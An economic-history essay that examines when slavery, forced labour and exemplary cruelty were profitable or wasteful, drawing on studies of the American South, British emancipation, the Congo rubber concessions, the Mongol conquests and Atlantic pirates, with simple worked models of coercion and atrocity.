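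Some of the planters' figures were no better. In 1790 Dubuc de Marentille calculated that a plantation with 80 slaves made 26,660 livres a year before the cost of feeding them, while 80 free workers would cost 28,800 livres in wages. He concluded that planters would have to abandon their land. But he assumed that free workers would be paid for 360 days a year. At Du Pont's figure of 300 days, wages would have been 24,000 livres, leaving a small profit.

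Other French opponents of slavery gave estimates of a slave's yearly cost that ranged from 288 to 500 livres. They also disagreed about who would gain from abolition. The mathematician Condorcet thought that free labour cost at least as much as slave labour, and that masters would lose from abolition but the nation would gain. In the terms used earlier, he thought slavery was privately efficient but socially inefficient.

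Du Pont's result depends heavily on the purchase price, which accounts for 240 of his 420 livres. But planters paid that price because they expected to earn it back with interest, so a high price suggests that owning captives was profitable and cannot be used to show that it was a mistake.

### The British experiment

In 1833 the British Parliament passed a law to free about 780,000 people in its American colonies, and it paid their owners £20 million in compensation. In *The Mighty Experiment*, Drescher (2004) describes how people at the time treated emancipation as a vast social experiment. Marques (2003), in a review of the book, says the main measure of success was whether free workers could produce more, at a lower cost, than the slaves of Cuba, Brazil and the United States.

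Haiti had already given people reason to doubt free labour. It had been the world's largest sugar exporter before its slaves freed themselves, and two or three decades later it exported almost none. Abolitionists replied that Haiti had been through a revolution and a civil war, so the collapse in exports proved nothing about free labour. Parliament was still cautious, and it made freed people do compulsory work for their former owners during a transition period called apprenticeship, which was meant to last until 1840.

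During apprenticeship, sugar output fell slightly, but the price in London rose. Campaigners got the compulsory work abolished in 1838, and output then fell much further. In the early 1840s Jamaica produced about half as much sugar as it had in the decade before emancipation. Freed people there could find empty land and grow their own food, so planters had to pay more for labour. In Barbados, which had hardly any spare land, output rose slightly.

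Until 1834 the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together, according to The New York Review of Books. Freed people would not accept the discipline and working conditions that had made sugar so profitable, and planters brought in indentured workers from Africa and Asia to replace them. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the tariffs that protected West Indian sugar, and their removal ruined dozens of British merchant houses.

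Drescher concludes that slavery was not a failing system when Britain ended it, and that Britain gave up a profitable business at great expense. Marques adds that many abolitionists had doubted that free labour could compete on plantations. (Why Parliament acted anyway is a separate question, about politics and moral change.)

Emancipation was an imperfect experiment, because British planters would have been short of workers even without it. Britain had banned its slave trade in 1807, and by 1834 the enslaved population had shrunk by about 11% in Jamaica and 25% in the newer sugar colonies, while rival planters in Cuba and Brazil were still importing captives. But the same law freed people in both Jamaica and Barbados, and the difference between the two islands suggests that free labour was cheap for planters mainly where free people had no better alternative.

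### Profit and output in the American South

In the early twentieth century the historian Ulrich Phillips argued that slavery in the United States had stopped being profitable and survived as a social institution. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this in 1958 by treating the purchase of a slave as an investment. They estimated what a field worker would earn the owner over a lifetime, subtracted the costs, and calculated the yearly return. On most cotton land it was roughly 4.5 to 8%, about as much as the owner could have earned elsewhere, and on the best land it was higher.

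We would expect an ordinary return in a working market. If slaves had brought unusually high returns, buyers would have bid up their price until the advantage disappeared. The price therefore already included the profits of slavery, and the people who gained most were those who owned slaves when prices rose.

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slave farms produced about 35% more than northern family farms from the same amounts of land, labour and equipment. They attributed much of this to the gang system, in which slaves worked in closely supervised teams at a forced pace. Critics attacked many of the book's claims, including the estimate that owners took only about 10% of what slaves produced. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later put the share at about half.

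The claim that slaves produced a lot has held up better. *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025) calls it generally accepted, and evidence from after the Civil War supports it. Farm output in the former slave states was 33% lower in 1880 than in 1860. Ransom and Sutch attributed the drop to freed people working less rather than to wartime destruction. Black men cut their hours by 15 to 20% and Black women by 40 to 55%, although many of the women were now looking after their own homes and children. Some landowners offered about two and a half times the normal wage to people who would work in gangs again, but few accepted.

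Smith had expected enslaved people to work less because they had no reason to work hard. In the American South, owners evidently used force effectively enough to get more work from people than they would have done freely, and output was high. Economic models of coercion address how pain can serve as an incentive.

Profit gave owners some reason to keep slaves alive, but its strength depended on the price of a replacement. Hornbeck and Logan quote a slaveholder who wrote in 1849 that farmers could once wear out one slave and buy another, but that slaves now cost too much compared with cotton. Du Pont had likewise treated early death as a running cost of 120 livres a year. An owner who thinks this way will protect a worker only while rest and food cost no more than a new worker.

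### Violence or better seed

Historians disagree about how much of the growth in cotton output was due to violence. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode collected records from 142 plantations and found that the average amount of cotton a slave picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), the historian Edward Baptist attributes this rise mainly to torture. Overseers weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day, whipped those who picked too little, and raised the quotas over time.

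Olmstead and Rhode attribute the rise in cotton-picking rates to better seed. Planters bred new varieties, partly from Mexican cotton, with larger bolls that were easier to pick. Picking rates rose much less for Sea Island cotton, a different species, even though its growers also whipped their slaves.

The Sea Island comparison makes seed a better explanation for the increase than violence. Planters were already using violence in 1801, so it could explain a fourfold rise only if it had become far more intense or more effective. Still, without violence, people might not have picked as fast as the new plants allowed. Henry Bibb, who escaped from slavery, described an enslaver who offered prizes for picking the most cotton, then used the results to set a minimum for each person and punished anyone who later picked less.

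Better seed as an explanation offers little reassurance to anyone who shares West's expectation that better tools would replace forced labour. New cotton plants hurt nobody in themselves, but they made each slave more valuable to own, as did the cotton gin, a machine that separates the fibre from the seeds. For the first half of the nineteenth century, better tools gave planters a reason to buy more people. West's expectation was eventually met for picking cotton, but mechanical pickers came into wide use only in the middle of the twentieth century.

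### How slavery could be both profitable and wasteful

Hornbeck and Logan accept that slavery made slaveholders rich, but argue that it was an enormous waste for the economy as a whole. They count everything a worker gives up or suffers, including exhaustion, fear and separation from family, as a cost of production. An employer of free workers has to take these costs into account, because free workers normally refuse a job unless the pay makes up for them, but an enslaver can impose them without paying.

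Let r be what an enslaved worker costs the enslaver each year, including upkeep and a yearly charge for the purchase price. Let c be the full cost of the work, including what the worker suffers. The economic gain from freeing one person is then

gain = c − r

This follows from two assumptions about markets. Planters buy slaves until one more would produce only as much as she costs them, so her output is worth r. Employers hire free workers until one more would produce only as much as the wage. When a slave is freed, the economy loses output worth r and avoids a cost of c. The freed person's output in the new job equals the wage, so the two cancel out.

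Suppose a slave produces 100 a year. The private cost r is also 100, made up of 50 for upkeep and 50 for the purchase price, and the full cost c is 250. Once free, the same person produces 60 and earns 60, which just makes up for the effort. The gain is 250 − 100 = 150, even though output has fallen by 40. It is divided like this:

| | Under slavery | After emancipation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
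| Owner, later employer | 100 − 50 = 50 | 60 − 60 = 0 | −50 |
| Worker | 50 − 250 = −200 | 60 − 60 = 0 | +200 |
| Both together | −150 | 0 | +150 |

The owner loses 50 a year, however carefully he calculates. (The table leaves the purchase price out of his costs because he has already paid it, and freeing the worker without compensation would not get it back.)

For the United States in 1860, Hornbeck and Logan put r at $60 a year per enslaved person, counting children and old people. About $30 of this was upkeep, and owners kept the other $30. They assume that a free person would have produced $40. Nobody knows c, so they estimate it in several ways:

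| Basis for the estimate | c | c − r | Total gain as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay offered for gang labour after emancipation | $100 | $40 | about 4% |
| The same, plus payment for control over the rest of a person's time | $180 | $120 | about 12% |
| The value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | about 35% |

The last estimate uses studies of how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If someone accepts a 1% higher risk of death each year for extra pay equal to 1.5 times their income, economists value that person's life at 150 times their income. Here that is $6,000, which at 7% interest yields $420 a year.

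The price people put on a small risk of death may be a poor guide to the cost of certain enslavement, and Hornbeck and Logan say it could be too high or too low. The lowest estimate is better grounded, because it comes from what landowners offered people who had done this work as slaves. But most of them turned the offer down, and the estimate leaves out whipping, rape and the sale of children. The size of the gain from emancipation is therefore very uncertain, though emancipation would be a loss only if c were below $60.

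Hornbeck and Logan estimate that the gain from emancipation equaled that from 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the time. On the highest of the three estimates, owners kept about 7 cents for every dollar of cost they imposed on the people they enslaved.

Bargaining could not end the waste, even if freedom was worth much more to enslaved people than to their owners, because enslaved people had too little to offer. Some did buy their freedom, but there were legal obstacles, and hardly anybody would lend them the money. Their losses were also mostly pain and fear, and avoiding these would not give them cash to pay an owner. In the example, freedom is worth 200 a year to the worker and costs the owner only 50, but a free worker who earns 60 and needs most of it for food cannot pay the owner 50.

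### Why another estimate has output rising

*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025), by contrast, uses a county-by-county model of the American economy in 1860 to estimate that complete emancipation would have raised GDP by 9.1%.

The 9.1% falls within Hornbeck and Logan's range of 4 to 35%, but it measures only a rise in output. Their range mostly counts relief from suffering, expressed as a share of GDP, and they expect actual output to fall.

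Output rises in the model because freed people can move. Slaveholders had put them where they brought the most profit, often in malarial counties that free workers avoided and where distance from the free states made escape harder. In the model, 69% of freed people go north, where workers produced more, and many leave farming. Manufacturing grows by 27% and services by 21%, more than offsetting a 5% fall in agriculture. If freed people have to stay in the South, GDP falls by 2.9%.

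Most freed people stayed in the South after the war. Allen and colleagues find that they moved much less than the model predicts, and suggest family ties, restrictive laws and racial violence as possible reasons. The version of the model in which they stay is therefore probably closer to what happened, and it predicts, as Hornbeck and Logan do, that output would fall.

The two studies also agree that enslaved people suffered huge losses. Allen and colleagues used army records to compare what forts paid free workers with what they paid the owners of hired slaves for the same jobs. They inferred that slaves received only about 18% of the value of their work. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who was hired out to a shipyard while enslaved, recalled that when he brought his owner six dollars, the owner sometimes gave him back six cents.

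In the model, freedom is worth as much to enslaved workers as a thirteenfold rise in what they received. The true value would be higher, because the model leaves out violence and humiliation except where they affect how much people work. After emancipation, slaveholders lose all their profits from slavery, and free workers end up 0.7% worse off because they face more competition for the best jobs. That small loss depends on the model's assumptions, and other research suggests that free people avoided living on the slave side of the border with free states. But if the model is right, even free workers who owned nobody had no material reason to want emancipation.

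### An owner who ignores the victim's costs

The difference between 100 and 250 in the worked example doesn't matter to an agent who cares only about profit. He compares what a slave produces with what she costs him, and he will stop using slaves only if free workers or machines become more profitable. If he were more intelligent, he might find such a machine sooner, but he might also choose better land, keep better records and catch more runaways.

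Merely competent agents would therefore have repeated much of the suffering under slavery in the same circumstances. Those circumstances were fairly specific, since planters needed crops that took a lot of supervised handwork, a supply of captives, and a state that would return people who escaped. Where these are missing, free workers can be more profitable, as they apparently were for growing grain in the northern colonies.

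Even slight benevolence would have changed the result. Suppose an owner gives the worker's losses a weight of a, where 0 means that he ignores them and 1 means that they matter to him as much as his own. In the example, he will free her if

a × 200 > 50

or if a is above 0.25. With Hornbeck and Logan's figures for 1860, the owner gives up $30 a year. The worker's net loss under slavery is $390 if c is $420, so the owner would free her if he gave her losses about a thirteenth of the weight of his own. If c is only $100, her net loss is $70, and the weight would have to be at least three sevenths.

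## When inflicting pain is a cheap way to get work done

Adam Smith thought violence was an expensive way to get people to work, yet slaveholders in the American South got a great deal of work by force. Economists have since modeled when an employer who cares only about money would inflict pain. In these models, the employer wants effort but can see only results, so rewards or punishments have to depend on results, even though a worker who tries hard may fail and one who slacks may get lucky.

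### Ten for a success or ten for a failure

Suppose that working hard costs a worker 4, in the same units as money, and raises the chance that a job succeeds from 0.4 to 0.8. If the employer offers a reward r for each success, hard work is worthwhile for the worker when

0.4 × r ≥ 4

so the reward must be at least 10. A hard worker earns it eight times in ten, which costs the employer 8 per job on average. After subtracting the effort, the worker is left with 8 − 4 = 4.

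The employer could instead threaten a beating that is as bad for the worker as losing 10, and carry it out after each failure. Hard work cuts the chance of failure from 0.6 to 0.2, so the threat motivates the worker exactly as well as the reward did. If beatings cost the employer almost nothing, he saves nearly all of the 8. The worker ends up at

−4 − 0.2 × 10 = −6

of which 2 comes from beatings for failures that happened despite hard work.

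Anyone who can do better than −6 by leaving will leave, so punishment alone works only on someone who is trapped. But an employer can also mix the two methods. If leaving is worth u to the worker, the cheapest mix is a reward of u + 6 for each success and a punishment of 4 − u for each failure:

| What leaving is worth to the worker | Reward per success | Punishment per failure | Employer's average wage bill per job |
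|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| −3 | 3 | 7 | 2.4 |
| −6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Employers rely more on pain when workers have worse alternatives. Michael Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, reached the same conclusion with a more general model. He found that threatening pain can be rational and that it falls on the poor, meaning people with bad alternatives. He used this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. Unlike adults, who could look for another job, children usually had nowhere to go.

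Free punishment also leads employers to demand effort that isn't worth making. If a success is worth V, hard work adds 0.4V to output. An employer who has to pay for effort wants it only when 0.4V is more than 8, which means V is above 20. An employer who can punish for free wants it whenever V is above zero, even though the worker loses 6 in effort and pain. When V is below 15, the worker loses more than the employer gains.

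### Spending money to make escape worse

Chwe's model takes the worker's alternatives as fixed. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) let the employer make them worse by using "guns", their term for means such as armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. If the employer buys an amount g of guns, a worker who refuses the job gets u − g instead of u.

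In the example, one more unit of guns lets the employer cut the reward by 1. He pays that reward eight times in ten, so he saves 0.8 per job on average. He will keep buying guns until the next unit costs that much. If jobs succeeded only half the time, a unit would save him 0.5. Guns are therefore worth most to employers who get the most effort from their workers.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a more productive employer uses more coercion and leaves the worker worse off, whereas in an ordinary labour market a worker often benefits from joining a more productive firm. A higher price for the product has a similar effect. Trade in slaves also harms the slaves, because it moves them to the owners who can profit most from their effort.

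In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion benefits the employer but always lowers total welfare. Each unit of guns in the example makes the worker worse off by 1, partly through lost pay and partly through extra pain, and saves the employer 0.8 before subtracting what he spends on the guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coercion typically increases efficiency in Chwe's model, where nobody spends anything on blocking escape.

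The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda, abducted three times as many 14-year-olds as 9-year-olds or 23-year-olds, according to Good Authority's *The political science of child soldiering in Africa*. Commanders discouraged escape by making recruits do things that would stop their families from taking them back. They did this more often to younger recruits, whom they also punished more and rewarded less. The chance that they forced a recruit to kill a relative fell by 0.9 percentage points with each year of age.

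Children fight less well than adults, so Beber and Blattman (2013), in *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion*, conclude that armed groups gain from recruiting children only if children are easier to intimidate, indoctrinate and misinform. The worked example assumes that workers' wants stay the same, but indoctrination can change them. Some of the abducted children came to believe in the group's cause.

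### Work that needs care

Pain is less useful for some kinds of work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes tasks that mainly need effort, such as carrying ore, from tasks that mainly need care, such as pruning a vine. Supervisors can make people carry more by hurting them, but ordinary rewards are better at getting people to work carefully.

Part of the reason is psychological. Fenoaltea cites evidence that anger makes people better at physical tasks but not at mental ones. Rauh and Seccia, in *Agency and Anxiety*, describe a related hypothesis that more anxiety helps calm people perform better but makes already anxious people perform worse. In the worked example, suppose fear cuts a hard worker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7. The employer then loses 0.1V per job, which is more than the 8 he saves on rewards if V, the value of a success,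 is above 80.

A resentful worker can also do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. Fenoaltea estimates that in the American South, the property a slave could easily harm was worth about a quarter of the price of an average slave. On a Roman vineyard, planting the vines alone cost about as much as a slave, even allowing for four dependants per worker. A Roman landowner therefore had more reason than a Southern one to worry about how his workers felt.

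At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. This fits Fenoaltea's account, but it also fits Chwe's, because skilled miners probably had better alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason coercion and skill seldom go together. If an employer coerces workers more as they become more productive, they have an incentive not to learn the job well.

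Kindness can also look like good management. John McDonogh, a New Orleans builder, let his skilled slaves buy their freedom. Fenoaltea suspects he did this out of philanthropy rather than to get careful work, because McDonogh turned down $5,000 for a man he had agreed to free for $600.

### Rubber in the Congo Free State

The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. When pneumatic tyres created a boom in demand for rubber, Leopold gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, sole rights to collect it in two northern river basins. He held a majority stake in both companies. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, by Lowes and Montero, describes how they operated between 1892 and 1906.

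One or two European agents ran each collecting post, and their pay depended on how much rubber came in. They counted the men in nearby villages and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. In one area, men spent around ten of every fourteen days in the forest to find it.

Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed men lived in the surrounding villages. The companies recruited these men from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to hurt the villagers. When a man brought in too little rubber, they might whip him, burn him, kill him or hold his family hostage until he delivered the rest. In July 1902 the sentries were holding 44 village chiefs prisoner around a single post.

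The companies also tried to control how much they spent on violence. One Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903, and soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they used, to show that they hadn't wasted it.

The case fits all three models fairly well. Collecting rubber was hard physical work that took no training. The companies used their censuses to stop people from moving away, and if a man left and missed his quota, they held his chief responsible. The companies also had not bought the villagers, so when Abir worked someone to death, it lost only the rubber that person would have collected, whereas a slaveholder would have lost an asset he had paid for. Lowes and Montero call the companies' profits exorbitant.

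Most of the rubber came from a delicate vine, and a man who expected to be whipped for bringing in too little rubber had little reason to tap it gently. By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the supply, and they left the next year amid growing condemnation in Europe. Using up the vines so quickly may not have been a financial mistake, because plantations elsewhere and later synthetic rubber pushed the price down sharply after 1910, so rubber left in the forest would have lost much of its value.

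An estimated 10 million people, about half the population, died across the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is uncertain and covers much more than the two concessions. Many died of hunger and disease, which spread partly because men forced to look for rubber couldn't tend their fields.

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by comparing people who live just inside the old concession borders with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, and the two sides were similar before the concessions. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling and about 26% less wealth, and the women and children were shorter for their age. The companies suffered almost none of this later harm. *Long Term Effects of a Commodity Boom* finds that in the Amazon, where traders also used forced labour to collect rubber,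 the areas best suited to rubber were richer in 1920 but had lost that advantage by 2010.

### Costs and motives that the models leave out

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model assumes that punishment is free for the employer, but Frances Xu Lee points out in *Costly Rewards and Punishments* (2019) that the punisher often loses something too. Pain damages workers' health, and injured workers produce less. Suppose each beating in the example costs the employer k in lost work and guards' wages. Punishment then costs him 0.2k per job, compared with 8 for rewards, so a selfish employer would prefer to pay only if k exceeded 40, four times the harm to the worker.

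Resistance can raise the cost of coercion much further. Enslaved Americans broke tools, pretended to be ill, set fires, ran away and sometimes killed their enslavers, as Lawrimore (2023) describes. Many owners responded by spending more on patrols rather than giving up violence, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict where guns are cheap.

The models may also make violence look more rational than it was. Chwe's own paper discusses "the dangers of rational-choice modeling". One danger is that a modeller can make almost any beating look like an incentive by picking suitable numbers afterwards. Christopher Blattman, drawing on work with the economist Suresh Naidu, stresses that American slaveholders also abused people for baser motives than profit, because the law allowed it. A more competent employer who cared only about money would have dropped any violence that wasn't profitable.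 To that extent, the models overstate R, the share of past cruelty that better agents would repeat.

The language of contracts can also mislead by making victims seem to have consented. A worker in these models "accepts" −6 if the alternative is −7, even when the employer made the alternative so bad. Economists have also been too willing to believe stories of real consent. Several repeated a tale that boatmen on the Yangtze hired a man to whip them so that nobody would slack. *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, traces the retellings, including one in a leading economics journal in 2015, and criticises economists for spreading the story without evidence.

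### What would make such cruelty irrational

The most reliable change is to give the worker a better alternative to staying. In the example, the employer has no use for punishment once leaving is worth 4 to the worker. Blattman reports that wages rose when it became harder for employers to use force, both on coffee farms in nineteenth-century Puerto Rico and more recently in the United Arab Emirates. But workers must be able to use their right to leave. Employers on turpentine farms in the American South, where the work was hard and swamps made escape difficult, kept using pain after the formal abolition of slavery.

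A shift towards work that must be done carefully also helps the people who do it, but those who still carry and dig gain nothing unless the new jobs are open to them.

Automation could remove the heavy, unskilled jobs for which pain works best, but only if the machine costs less than the worker it replaces. A machine that costs 7 per job saves money for an employer who pays 8 in rewards, but not for one who can get the same work with threats that cost almost nothing. Employers who can use force therefore have the least reason to buy machines. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion increases if a machine makes each remaining worker more productive.

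A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. After the Black Death, many serfs in western Europe could find better opportunities in towns, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, forced labour spread as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a shortage increases coercion when it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives, and they think this is probably what happened in the east.

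Better surveillance would reduce the pain without ending the coercion. An employer who could see effort perfectly would need to threaten beatings only for slacking. Nobody would then slack, so he would never have to beat anyone. The worker would still exert the full effort without pay, which would leave him at −4 instead of −6. The surveillance could also make runaways easier to catch.

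## Cruelty used as an example to others

An employer who beats a worker usually wants to change that worker's behavior. Rulers and armies have also used exemplary cruelty, which is severe harm done to some people mainly so that others who hear of it will submit. The ruler needn't enjoy suffering, but he needs an audience, so he has a reason to make the harm public and hard to forget.

### Machiavelli and Schelling on the uses of cruelty

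In *The Prince*, Machiavelli (1532) asked why some cruel rulers stay secure for years while others soon lose power. His main example of success was Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army of ancient Syracuse. Agathocles called the people and the senate together as if to discuss public business, and his soldiers then killed all the senators and the richest citizens. His subjects never conspired against him afterwards, even when Carthage defeated him twice and besieged the city.

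Machiavelli concluded that a ruler uses cruelty well if his security requires it and he does it all at once, then stops. Cruelty that starts small and grows is used badly, because subjects who keep suffering new injuries never feel safe, so the ruler must always be ready to use force against them.

*The Prince* also argues that cruelty can be merciful. Cesare Borgia's harsh methods brought peace to the Romagna, a region of Italy, while the Florentines let rival factions ruin the town of Pistoia because they didn't want to seem cruel. Machiavelli reasoned that a few executions hurt only the people executed, whereas disorder hurts everybody. On this view, even a ruler who cares about his subjects might make an example of some of them.

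Machiavelli already knew how his cases had ended, which made it easy to explain failures away. Oliverotto da Fermo murdered his uncle and other leading citizens at a banquet and took over their town, much as Agathocles had done. A year later Borgia captured him by a trick and had him strangled. Machiavelli blamed Oliverotto's fall on the trick, not on his cruelty. His examples show that a cruel ruler can be secure, but they are weak evidence that cruelty made him secure.

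In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of a 1966 book on strategy, the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how cruelty might have this effect. He distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing somebody into handing it over. Soldiers used brute force when they exterminated Comanches to clear them off the land, and coercion when they raided some Comanche villages to make other Comanches behave, although the two kinds of raid might have looked the same to the victims.

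According to Schelling, hurting people gains nothing directly and works only because of what they expect to happen next. He therefore calls the power to hurt a form of bargaining power. People must expect the harm, and they must be able to avoid it by giving in, since someone who will die whatever he does has no reason to obey.

A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards because the Danes submitted to the Germans. But people may not believe a threat until they have seen something like it happen. Schelling quotes the Greek soldier Xenophon, whose commander burned several villages to the ground. The commander then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the other inhabitants that they would lose their own houses and crops unless they came down and submitted.

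Schelling also warns against looking for a shrewd purpose behind every massacre, because he thinks soldiers often kill out of revenge, custom or excitement. When the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099 after a long siege, they slaughtered its people in a frenzy.

### When an atrocity pays

Suppose an army has just captured a city and is deciding whether to massacre its people. The massacre would cost the army k, which includes the time it takes and the taxes that the dead would have paid. The army still has n cities to capture. Without the massacre, a share p₀ of them would surrender, and with it the share would be p₁. Each surrender saves the army s by sparing it a siege. On average, the massacre pays if

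n × (p₁ − p₀) × s > k

Suppose a massacre sets the army back by k = 5, each surrender saves it s = 4, and n = 10 cities are left to capture. If the massacre raised the surrender rate from 0.3 to 0.6, three more cities would surrender, saving the army 12, for a net gain of 7. With only four cities left, the massacre would save 4.8, for a net loss of 0.2. A conqueror therefore has more reason to commit an atrocity at the start of a campaign than at the end.

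Whether an atrocity raises p₁ depends on how the other cities see their options. Suppose a city would lose 20 in tribute and conscripts by surrendering, and has a 30% chance of holding out if it resists. If it expects to lose 25 when the army takes the city by force, its average loss from resisting is 0.7 × 25 = 17.5, so it resists. After hearing of a massacre, it may expect to lose 100 instead. Its average loss from resisting is then 70, so it surrenders.

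But this works only if the army keeps its word. If it massacres a share b of the cities that surrender, surrendering costs

20 + 80 × b

on average, which is more than 70 once b is above 0.625. Beyond that point, further massacres of people who surrendered make others more likely to fight.

The first sum also assumes that a single atrocity is enough. At a surrender rate of 0.6, four of the ten cities will still resist. If the army has to massacre each of them to keep its threat believable, it spends another 20. The total cost is then 25 and the saving only 12, so the policy loses money even though the first atrocity looked profitable on its own. In this example, massacring every city that resists saves more than it costs only if it raises the surrender rate to about 0.75 or higher.

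### How the Mongols treated cities

The Mongols conquered most of Central Asia and Persia in the thirteenth century and invaded Russia and Hungary. In *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty*, Gießauf argues that their atrocities were a deliberate strategy. When a city resisted, the Mongols called it a "bad city", drove its people outside the walls and killed them. If a ruler submitted early, he might keep his throne and his people might live.

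The Mongols also forced captives to march ahead of their army, fill in moats and lead assaults. This saved Mongol lives, and defenders hesitated to shoot at their own relatives.

Some of the evidence comes from people who met the Mongols or their victims. Roger of Torre Maggiore, a churchman they captured in Hungary in 1241, described people so frightened by news of a nearby massacre that they couldn't lift their arms. Thomas of Spalato, an archdeacon on the Adriatic coast who probably talked to refugees, reported that Mongols rode along the Danube with dead children on their lances to terrify the people on the other bank. He also wrote that they beheaded a crowd of captives and left the bodies clothed so that nobody would think they had killed for loot. But he adds that the killers then feasted, danced and laughed among the dead, so some of them seem to have enjoyed the killing, even if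 their commander had a strategy.

The campaign in Central Asia and Persia from 1219 is a better test, because the Mongols captured many cities in quick succession. Their treatment of these cities varied:

| City | What its people did | What the Mongols did |
|---|---|---|
| Bukhara, 1220 | The garrison fought on in the citadel | Killed the garrison's men, enslaved their families, spared the townspeople |
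| Merv, 1221 | Surrendered on a promise of fair treatment | Killed nearly everyone |
| Nishapur, 1221 | Had killed Genghis Khan's son-in-law, then offered to surrender | Refused the offer and killed nearly everyone |
| Herat, 1221 | Surrendered on a promise of safety | Killed the garrison, spared the inhabitants |
| Herat, 1222 | Rebelled | Massacred the population |

*Ways of the World with Sources* quotes the Persian historian Juvaini, who wrote that at Bukhara the Mongols spared no male defender taller than the butt of a whip. They spared other townspeople but conscripted the fit men among them for the attack on Samarkand.

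Bukhara and Herat fit the theory of exemplary cruelty, but Merv does not, since its people surrendered and were killed anyway. John of Plano Carpini, a friar whom the pope sent to the Mongol court in 1245, listed the Mongols' bad faith towards people who surrendered as one subject of his chapter on their warfare. He also wrote that they never spared nobles. Many of those who decided whether a city resisted were nobles, who had little to gain by surrendering if they believed this.

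Gießauf points out that several cities surrendered promptly, and quotes the historian David Morgan's judgement that "there can be no disputing that it worked". Morgan's judgement is too confident, because nobody knows how likely the cities were to surrender without the cruelty. The Mongols won most of their battles, and the shah who ruled Central Asia and Persia was fleeing from them, so many cities might have surrendered even if the Mongols had spared their prisoners. Gießauf also cites the military historian Stephen Turnbull's observation that the Mongols took cities more easily in Central Asia than in China, where people had dealt with nomads for centuries, so part of the terror may have come from the attackers' strangeness.

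Terror also did not reliably produce obedience. Herat rebelled within months of surrendering, even though the Mongols had destroyed Merv and Nishapur earlier the same year. Merv's people rebelled again as well. The Mongols answered with more massacres, a pattern Machiavelli called cruelty badly used.

Chroniclers put the death toll at Merv between 700,000 and 1.3 million. Modern historians think the city could never have held so many people. Exaggerated reports may have helped the Mongols, because a rumour can raise p₁ without adding to k.

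But the real destruction was bad enough to hurt later Mongol rulers, who wanted taxes from the same land. History Today's *The Mongol Invasion of Eastern Persia 1220-1223* quotes Juvaini, who wrote a few decades later that Bukhara and Samarkand had more or less recovered. But he said that in Khorasan, the region around Merv, Nishapur and Herat, every town and village had been pillaged and its people massacred several times. A general who won't have to govern a province can leave its lost taxes out of k.

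### Pirates and the black flag

The economist Peter Leeson makes a similar argument about pirates in the Atlantic and Caribbean in the early eighteenth century. *Pirational choice* (Leeson 2010) argues that fighting was the main drawback of piracy, because a battle could kill members of the crew, damage their ship or sink the one they wanted to rob. Pirates therefore promised to kill crews that resisted and to spare crews that surrendered.

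Once pirates had captured a ship, killing its crew brought them no immediate benefit, and the victims might fight back in desperation. Leeson thinks pirates killed crews anyway because other ships would hear about it.

Leeson models this as a game in which the merchant crew first chooses whether to resist, and the pirates then choose whether to kill them. Because of the effect on their reputation, the pirates would rather kill a crew that resisted and spare one that surrendered. The crew foresees this and surrenders. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that pirates gain more from the reputation than they lose by killing. This is the condition n × (p₁ − p₀) × s > k, and evidence is needed to show whether pirates met it.

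His best evidence is from 1718, when Captain William Wyer asked his men whether they would defend their ship against an unknown vessel that was approaching. They said they would fight Spaniards but not pirates, and they abandoned ship when the attackers turned out to be Blackbeard's crew. The *Boston News-Letter* reported the same year that stories of pirates butchering crews that resisted made sailors refuse to fight. In 1721 the British government tried to use the law to make armed merchant ships resist, but failed.

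These cases suggest that the pirates' reputation mattered, but they don't show how much. Pirate ships often carried at least three times as many men as their targets, so many crews would probably have surrendered anyway.

Merchant crews could tell from the black flag that their attackers were pirates. Spanish coastguards also seized ships, but the law limited what they could do to prisoners, and flying a pirate flag could get them hanged. Pirates already faced hanging, so flying the flag didn't add to their punishment. Many crews had their own designs, with skeletons, hourglasses or bleeding hearts. Leeson attributes this to fearsome crews wanting to keep the benefit of their own reputations. If every crew had flown the same flag, weak crews could have profited from atrocities that others had committed.

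Pirates still had reason to torture captives after a surrender, because captives could hide their valuables or throw them overboard. Leeson distinguishes torture for information, which might reveal hidden money, from torture for reputation, which punished people for destroying things that nobody could now recover. In his account, the second kind was meant to discourage later captains from doing the same. One captain whom Edward Low captured dropped a bag of 11,000 gold coins into the sea. Low cut off the man's lips, cooked them in front of him, and then murdered the whole crew of 32.

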